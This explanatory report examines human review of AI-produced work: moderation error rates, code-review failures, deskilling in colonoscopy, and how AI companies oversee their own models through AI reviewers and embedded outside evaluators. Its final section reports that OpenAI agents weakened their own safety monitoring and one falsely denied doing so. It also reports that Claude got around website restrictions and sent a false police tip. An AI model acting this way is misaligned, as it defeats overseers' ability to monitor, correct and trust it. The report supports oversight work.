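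Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company measures errors by having people label samples of posts it has acted against. Two people may label the same post, with a third to break ties. Precision is the share of these actions that were correct. At the end of the first half of 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one Facebook action in 11 was a mistake.

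Meta has also given a more reassuring figure, saying it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in one quarter of 2025. Both figures can be true because the second is a share of all posts, most of which nobody would consider removing. There are hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million wrongful removals. Precision also combines the decisions of AI systems and human reviewers, so it can't show which is more accurate.

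The precision figure is useful because people supply the labels. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 90 of the removals are wrong. Independent human labellers who find all 90 would report a precision of 91%. If the platform saves money by having a similar model label the posts, and that model repeats half of the mistakes, it would approve 45 of the wrongful removals. Measured precision would rise to 95.5%, even though the removal decisions were the same.

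Meta's prevalence figures show how much labelling can matter. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new workflows, which had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. In the same document, Meta said it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credited language models with closing gaps in its enforcement. Meta may well be right, but the fall is about the same size as the Instagram rise it attributed to changes in labelling, and it coincided with a new method of measurement. Meta could separate the effects of enforcement and measurement by having people label samples from both periods under the same instructions.

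Keeping enough human labels to measure precision need not take much work. Estimating a precision of 91% to within one percentage point takes a random sample of about 3,100 posts, or about 210 hours if two people spend two minutes each on every post. Doing this separately in 80 languages would take nearly 17,000 hours, about one working day for a workforce the size of the one laid off in Barcelona. Separate samples matter because a global average can hide a failure in a smaller language. If precision fell from 91% to 60% in a language that accounts for 1% of removals, the global figure would drop by only 0.3 percentage points.

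Prevalence is harder to measure because violations are rare. At 0.075% of views, reviewers would have to look at about 133,000 randomly chosen views to find 100 violations. AI can reasonably do most of that labelling, as long as experts regularly label part of the sample without seeing the AI's answers. These experts need to know the rules and the local language well, and they include the kind of staff whose jobs TikTok put at risk in Dublin.

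The Digital Services Act also lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. The body's decisions don't bind the platform, and its cases are a poor guide to the overall error rate because only determined users are likely to bring them. But the people who decide the cases work for neither the platform nor its contractors, so they may notice kinds of mistakes that the platform's model and labellers both miss.

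## Why do reviewers miss errors in AI-produced work?

Most of the checkpoints described so far depend at some stage on a person noticing an error. A programmer has to see the fault in a code change, and a doctor has to remember that the plan was to stop a drug. They might miss an error made by AI for at least five reasons.

Reviewers may have too little time for each item. Automation bias may lead them to accept the machine's output. They may anchor on a finished draft and check whether it makes sense instead of working out what it should contain. Their vigilance may fall because errors are rare. They may also have lost some skill because they now do less of the work themselves.

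All five causes lead to an approved error, so counting missed errors doesn't show which cause was involved. Researchers can find out with an experiment that changes one condition and keeps the work the same.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Give some reviewers twice as long per item | They catch more errors |
| Automation bias | Tell some reviewers that AI did the work and others that a colleague did | Those who believe AI did it miss more |
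| Anchoring | Have some reviewers write their own answer before seeing the draft | They catch more errors, whoever wrote the draft |
| Falling vigilance | Vary the share of items that are faulty | Reviewers miss a larger share when errors are rarer |
| Loss of skill | Take the AI away and follow the same people | They do worse than before they used AI, and recover only with practice |

Writing an answer first also takes time, so a fair test of anchoring would give both groups the same total time. The causes can also reinforce each other. For example, a reviewer with 30 items left at the end of the day has more reason to trust the machine.

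### Supervising machines before language models

Psychologists studied most of these problems in factories and cockpits long before AI wrote code. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. The operator of an automated plant mostly watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires a feel for the process that comes from regular practice, which the operator no longer gets.

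People also struggle to keep watching something that rarely changes. Bainbridge cited research from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on it for more than about half an hour. A 2020 blog commentary, also titled *Ironies of automation*, applied this to drivers of self-driving cars, who may have to take over in an emergency.

The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to review, because a pull request gives the reviewer something to read, and the reviewer can decide when to start and take breaks. Bainbridge's point about practice applies more easily, since a programmer who mostly reviews AI-written code writes less code.

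Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two related failures. Complacency means not checking the machine enough. Automation bias includes following the machine's wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the machine gave no warning. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed for their attention. A programmer with their own code to finish while AI-written changes wait for review is in a similar position. In ordinary workplaces, complacency is therefore hard to distinguish from lack of time.

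### Does an AI label make reviewers careless?

Recent experiments mostly don't show that people check code less carefully when they believe AI wrote it. This suggests that automation bias isn't the main problem in code review.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code before October 2021, but some passages carried a label that named a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one.

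Participants spent more time looking at labelled passages, up to 60% more when the code was more complex. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers interpret as no change in thoroughness. Participants may have spent part of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of them used in their review. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure how many each participant found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. The researchers cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs.

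*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that did measure errors. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, varying the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. The label had no statistically supported effect on developers' decisions, but greater complexity made them more likely to accept incorrect revisions.

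The evidence suggests that developers missed errors because the code was hard to follow, not because they trusted AI. It doesn't rule out automation bias, since the AI label may have made some developers relax and others suspicious, and the two effects could cancel out. Developers may also have assumed that AI had helped with all the code, regardless of the label.

Rahman and colleagues describe two smaller studies in which people were, if anything, more critical of work attributed to a machine. In one, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. In the other, a study of 28 students, those who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures.

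None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens as people get used to a tool. Automation bias might develop only after a reviewer has approved a hundred good changes in a row. Approvals rose among people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which could reflect growing automation bias or an improvement in the agents' code.

### Why clean code and passing tests are persuasive

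Reviewers can't verify every line, so they look for signs of quality. Clean, well-organized code used to be a reasonable sign, because an author who was careful with names and comments had often been careful with the logic too. But a language model can write clean code even when the logic is wrong.

Suppose 10% of code changes are faulty. When people wrote the code, 90% of the sound changes and 30% of the faulty ones looked polished. A polished change then had a 3.6% chance of being faulty and a messy one had a 44% chance, so it made sense to spend more time on the messy ones. If AI now writes the code and 95% of both sound and faulty changes look polished, a polished change has a 10% chance of being faulty. For a reviewer who still skims polished code, the skimmed changes are now nearly three times as likely to be faulty.

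The reviewer in this example can miss errors without trusting AI at all, just by keeping a habit that worked before. That may be why labels make so little difference.

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, tested one such sign, the comments that explain what code does. Programmers first tried to solve a JavaScript problem without AI, then received an AI-generated solution with or without AI-written comments. The researchers measured how similar each programmer's final answer was to the AI's solution. The comments significantly affected how much of the solution programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise. Comments don't change what a program does, but they can legitimately help a reader understand it. The experiment therefore shows that presentation affects how much programmers adopt, but not that it leads them to accept more errors.

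Passing tests can mislead reviewers in a similar way. A test can catch only the kinds of failure its author thought of. If an AI agent misunderstands a request and then writes both the code and the tests, the wrong code may pass because the tests are based on the same misunderstanding. Reviewers can also rely on tests more when they think a machine wrote the code. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when the change was labeled as machine-written.

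### What reviewers say about trust

Many reviewers know that AI's code can look better than it is. Of the 239 reviewers in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, discussed earlier, 52.7% had high or very high initial trust in code written by people, but only 15.5% had that much trust in AI-written code. When the 158 who found AI-written changes harder to approve were asked why, 46 mentioned code that is plausible but wrong, and 64 mentioned that AI misses the context of the project.

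The reviewers also described using different evidence to decide that a change was ready.

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behavior are what most often convinces them | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Their own reasoning through critical cases is what most often convinces them | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
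| They rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| They ask the responsible person for clarification | 70.9% | 50.0% |

Reviewers said they use tests more for AI-written code but are less often satisfied by them. This makes sense if tests can reveal faults but passing them proves little. Requests for clarification also fell, which is more worrying. The person who prompted the AI may not be able to explain the code, so the reviewer has to work out what it was meant to do.

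These answers describe what reviewers say they do, and the order of the questions may again have exaggerated the contrast. Reviewers also may not have enough time to reason through every critical case. At the company with the 2x target, reviewers silently approved half of all changes, although they may have read some of those carefully.

Experience doesn't seem to explain the lower trust. Neither years of development nor years of code review predicted how much less a respondent trusted AI-written code. In a separate analysis, Rahman and colleagues also found no evidence that code review experience affected the gap in how readily respondents would accept changes without further explanation.

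### What practitioners blame

Agarwal and colleagues built a theory from practitioners' writing, and it places lack of time near the start of the problem. They collected 38,709 documents, used a language model to label passages in a random sample of 3,100, and then worked out by hand how the ideas fit together. The theory has 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. Practitioners disagree about three of the relationships.

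One theory is that AI produces more code, which gives each reviewer more to read. Reviewers then read less closely and become less motivated, which makes them read even less closely. In this theory, polished code also makes reviewers read less closely because, as one practitioner put it, "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", while skepticism about AI makes them slower but helps them find more faults.

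The theory also includes feedback loops that could worsen the problem over time. People learn to review partly by reading code carefully and by writing it, so if they skim more and write less, they become worse reviewers. They also understand less of their own codebase, which makes the next change harder to judge. Even an attentive reviewer can lose this understanding by concentrating on a change's overall purpose and leaving the details to AI.

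The theory is weak evidence of what causes missed errors. Its sources are opinions, many from enthusiastic early adopters or companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of them. Practitioners can also report only the lapses they know about. Someone who missed a fault because they had anchored on a draft probably won't realize it, while a long queue of work to review is easy to notice. This could make lack of time look more important than it is.

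The theory is more useful for deciding what researchers should measure. It predicts, for example, that reviewers with lighter workloads will find more faults even in polished code. If they don't, hiring more reviewers won't solve the problem.

### What if errors become rare?

Reviewers may pay less attention as AI improves, because they find fewer errors. Someone who reviews 20 changes a day will see about one faulty change a day if 5% are faulty, but only one a week if 1% are. After several days without a fault, spending less time looking for the next one is partly rational.

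The experiments on labels can't show whether this happens. Khojah and colleagues, for instance, planted faults in all four files, far more than a reviewer would expect in so little code. People may search much harder in a laboratory where faults are common than at work, where most changes are fine.

Fewer errors can escape even when reviewers become less vigilant, if the AI makes fewer errors to begin with. In the invented firm from the start, reviewers caught 60% of the 50 faulty items among 1,000, so 20 escaped. If better AI cut the fault rate to 1%, only ten items would be faulty. Even if less attentive reviewers caught just 20% of those, only eight would escape.

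The result changes if the firm also triples its output. It would then have 30 faulty items, and reviewers would miss 24 of them. The remaining faults may also be more serious or harder to spot than the ones AI no longer makes. Falling vigilance is therefore most dangerous when volume rises quickly or when rare errors can do most of the harm.

### Did doctors lose skill after using AI?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. Doctors are usually judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma.

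Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from about three months before and after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

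The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed the same, which suggests that detection fell mainly for less dangerous growths.

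However, this was a before-and-after comparison with no group of doctors who never used AI. The number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

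Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The study also has no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths as they withdrew the camera. Those data would have helped distinguish hurried examinations from a loss of ability.

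The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, though chance could explain the drop among the men. Detection fell most at the centers that started with the highest rates, which may partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The results with AI are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% they had achieved without it in the first period. Chance could explain this difference too. But if it is real, a heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

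Budzyń and colleagues instead think that AI exposure weakened the doctors' own performance and that the software only partly made up for it. If so, earlier randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because they measured it against doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. The data fit both explanations.

### Lost ability or a change of habit?

A doctor might still be able to find adenomas unaided but be used to waiting for the software's marks. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when a tool reliably takes over one part of the job, doctors may shift their attention to other parts. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

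In another letter on the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image while AI was helping them, and the doctors mistook normal tissue for growths more often. The shorter eye movements suggest that the doctors searched less, and the extra false alarms are consistent with them following the AI's wrong marks. Both behaviours are forms of automation bias.

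A Norwegian trial measured how often doctors found polyps (growths on the bowel wall) after hospitals took the AI away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

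| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower (95% confidence interval 24% lower to 12% higher), before adjustment for differences between patients. A modest loss of skill is still possible. A loss as large as the 30% fall in unadjusted odds in Poland looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because these doctors had about a year and a half more experience by the last phase, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

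The Polish doctors kept using AI on some days while the researchers measured their work on other days, whereas the doctors in Norway no longer had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would fit a change of habit better than a lost ability, which should take practice to recover.

Other evidence of skill loss is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence besides the Polish study. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

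This evidence does not establish whether programmers or clinicians will lose skills over many years of letting AI do their work. The Polish study covered three months, and its doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, so they gave up far less practice than a programmer who has stopped writing code.

### When do people reject good work or do better with AI?

Reviewers can also be too suspicious. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents what they would do if they could not verify part of a change in time but thought it was probably not wrong. For a human-written change, 19.4% would block approval until they had resolved the uncertainty, compared with 43.9% for an AI-written change. If these reviewers are right that the code is probably fine, most of the changes they block will be sound. Blocking them may be worthwhile for a payment system but wasteful for a page's colors.

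Some doctors may also ignore useful advice. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that aversion to the software was one reason it didn't help the experienced doctors in Norway, some of whom found its sound signal disturbing. The trial didn't test this explanation, and the software may have added little to what the doctors already saw.

In other settings, AI has clearly helped experts. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial with 795 patients. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 59.1% of patients, compared with 46.6% without it. The gain was significant among experts but not among less experienced doctors. This is the reverse of the Norwegian result, so experience alone doesn't predict who will benefit.

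Doctors and software have different weaknesses in this task. The software can't steer the camera, so it depends on the doctor to bring a growth into view. The doctor may overlook a growth on the screen, and the software can point it out. The Danish trial didn't test the software alone, but the software could not have examined a patient by itself, so in that sense the pair did better than either could have alone.

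When AI marks a spot on the screen, a doctor can check it quickly by looking there again. A reviewer reading a 500-line code change written by AI has no such spot to check. This may be one reason AI can improve a doctor's detection while AI-written code makes a reviewer's job harder. People are better placed to catch errors when AI points to possible ones in someone's work than when AI produces the work and they have to find the errors themselves.

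### Do training, warnings and explanations help?

General training hasn't worked well. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias, which affects both experts and beginners. Their review covers research up to 2010, mostly on machines that gave simple alarms or recommendations, so training for work with language models might do better. But telling reviewers to be careful doesn't give them more time or a better way to find faults.

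Warning reviewers that AI wrote something has had mixed effects. The warning made the practitioners in the eye-tracking experiment look longer and seems to have helped some of the 28 students, but it made no detectable difference to the 385 developers' decisions. A warning gives reviewers a reason to be suspicious but doesn't show them where to look, and once nearly every change carries one, it no longer distinguishes one change from another.

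More specific warnings may work better. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite research by Kunar and Watson (2023) in which stressing that detection software can be wrong helped people find cancers. Such a warning could list what the tool tends to miss, such as flat growths or, in a medical note, symptoms the patient mentioned only once.

An explanation can help reviewers understand a change, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing, particularly if the same model writes both. One reviewer told Rahman and colleagues, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." A useful explanation would give the reviewer something to check independently, such as an input and the output the code should produce for it.

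The reviewers who rewrite part of the logic themselves come closest to the test for anchoring, because they have to produce their own answer. They would be better protected if they did this before reading the AI's version. Few reviewers would have time to do this for every change, so it makes most sense for short passages where a mistake would do serious harm.

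## How are AI companies overseeing work that their own models do?

AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. At Anthropic, Claude may write training code, review it, and help grade the tests that show whether the next Claude is better. A fault in training code could spread further than one in an online shop's code, because it could end up in the next model or in the tools the company uses to test it, and then distort later checks.

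Reviewers at these companies also have to consider whether the AI might try to evade their review. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developers', might try to corrupt its successor. Most code review assumes that the author is honest, whereas financial auditors have always had to plan for fraud.

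### What Anthropic's figures cover

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into production as of May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because the tracking misses some of Claude's code. Still, counting lines gives a long routine file more weight than a short decision about how to train a model.

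At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But reviewers have to handle all of that code, whether or not it is useful, and Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck.

An AI reviewer now reads nearly every pull request at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a team of agents looks for bugs in parallel, filters out false alarms and ranks the remaining bugs by severity. The average review takes about 20 minutes. The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54% since the company began using the tool.

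Anthropic doesn't say how many of those comments came from people, and the AI could have written all of them. The AI finds at least one issue in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Its rate for all pull requests is presumably between those two figures, and 54% is within that range.

The share of pull requests with a human comment may have fallen. Code output per engineer tripled in the year before the announcement. If the number of pull requests also tripled while people commented on only as many as before, the share would have dropped from 16% to about 5%. At the company with the 2x target, human comments did become rarer as AI reviews spread.

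Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. This is encouraging, but engineers may ignore warnings they think are trivial without marking them. Anthropic doesn't report how many findings led to a change in the code.

The company also tested its reviewer on old changes and estimated that the reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs that caused earlier incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. This is better evidence than a count of comments because all these bugs reached production. The checks in place at the time had missed them, so the result also gives some idea of what the AI adds.

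For the same reason, the test can't show whether the AI is a better reviewer than people. To find out, Anthropic would also have to run it on bugs that people caught and see how many it missed. The company doesn't say how many bugs it examined. If there were 30 and the AI caught 10, the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 53%. Anthropic also doesn't say how many other warnings the AI raised on the same changes, or whether an engineer would have acted on the right one. People probably wrote much of the older code, so the AI might do worse on code written by Claude, whose blind spots it may share.

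### Does a person still approve every change?

According to Anthropic's announcement, the AI reviewer doesn't approve pull requests because approval is "still a human call". But Wang reports that the Claude Code team lets some changes merge without human approval. Neither source gives the share of changes merged this way.

Even when a person approves a change, they may not read it closely. Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, said at an event summarized by O'Reilly that for most pull requests, the human reviewer skims for obvious problems and violations of design principles and assumes the code works as intended. The engineer who submits a change is responsible for it from start to finish, including any bugs that appear after release. Wu said senior engineers would otherwise be "drowning in AI-generated stuff" without knowing how thoroughly anyone had tested it.

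Anthropic has openly moved responsibility for checking that code is correct from the author's colleagues to the AI reviewer, the automatic tests and the author. The AI reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs behind past incidents, although it probably catches a larger share of ordinary bugs, which are easier to find. Correctness therefore depends heavily on how well the code's author understands it.

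According to Wu, Anthropic still expects engineers to understand every line an agent writes, at least for now, so that they can respond quickly to incidents and avoid unknown security holes. The volume of code makes this difficult. An engineer who needed half an hour a day to reread their merged code in 2024 would need four hours for eight times as much. Wu didn't say how Anthropic checks that engineers understand the code.

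### When Claude grades Claude's work

Anthropic also uses a Claude model to judge which of its coding agents' sessions succeed. By that measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

A lenient judge could inflate that figure. If the true success rate were 70%, a judge that passed every real success and a fifth of the failures would produce a measured rate of 76%. That much leniency couldn't explain a 50-point rise unless newer models had also become much better at making failures look like successes. Anthropic could check for this by having engineers grade a random sample of sessions without seeing the judge's verdicts.

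Anthropic checked for bias in a related test. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off track, and had various models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, with access to how the session turned out, judged each suggestion against the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from the best model in April 2026 higher 64% of the time. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. So the judge doesn't simply favor AI, but it could still share the models' mistakes about which research is worthwhile.

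The company's other evidence that Claude's code works is that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. This may well be because the code is better, but it may also be because staff now check the code less closely, as may have happened with people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests.

### Incidents during routine work

In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

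Whatever the cause, a monitor is unreliable if the agent it watches can change it. The false denial also matters, because reviewers often ask whoever did the work to explain it. Financial auditors can't rely on a manager's explanation alone, and AI companies have at least as much reason to look for evidence beyond an agent's own account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued the same month that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

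Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip went to spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

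The delay is more worrying than the tip because companies that let AI-written code go live with little human review, such as Intercom, rely on noticing problems quickly and undoing them. That approach fails if nobody notices for two months, and a company can't undo what its agent has sent to someone else's website. To prevent a recurrence, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

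Outsiders have also looked for weaknesses in the companies' monitoring. Early in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system. Later that year, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system. Both tests found several new vulnerabilities, which the companies can now fix. There were probably more to find, since each test involved only one or two people for three weeks.

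### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside groups used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that this is too late because some of the most serious risks arise while the company uses a model internally. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Apollo points to an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

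In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access that month.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work on these terms. Its six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains, but it can require some redactions. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

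A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and Transluce will assess OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

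The table compares three of these arrangements, using the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's posts quoted by Mowshowitz, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and METR's reports on Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
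| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | None reported | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
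| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refusals to confirm information affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but the public won't learn what it finds. The full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly if it has a dispute with the company.

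Apollo's rule on conversations could also keep useful information from the public. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitor often fails and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo must find its own evidence or leave the claim out. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined, so readers would at least know that something is missing.

### What METR could tell the public

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early example of what deeper access can produce, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use.

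METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

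Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The main benchmark analysis METR published gives an estimate of 1.9 times, but other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The redacted evidence may have helped METR choose between these estimates, though METR says much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation.

The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also saw the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The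 public statement was consistent with the central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's reviews can also lead to changes. After examining Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said in May that it expected the company to update the public version in line with its updated review.

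### Can a company narrow the access it grants?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

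Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its reviews of the August risk report. Those reviews are some evidence that social ties haven't stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic, though they can't show whether METR would have been harsher without those ties. The point about authority still stands, because Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary, whereas a bank can't send its government supervisor away. Like an audit, METR's access can embarrass a company into changing course, but it isn't a new checkpoint in the strict sense because METR can't block a training run or a release.

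OpenAI's program is the clearest example of a company promising outside assessors more access than its agreements give them. Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticizes the narrow scope of the assessments and says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so employees with complaints may be the least likely to speak up.

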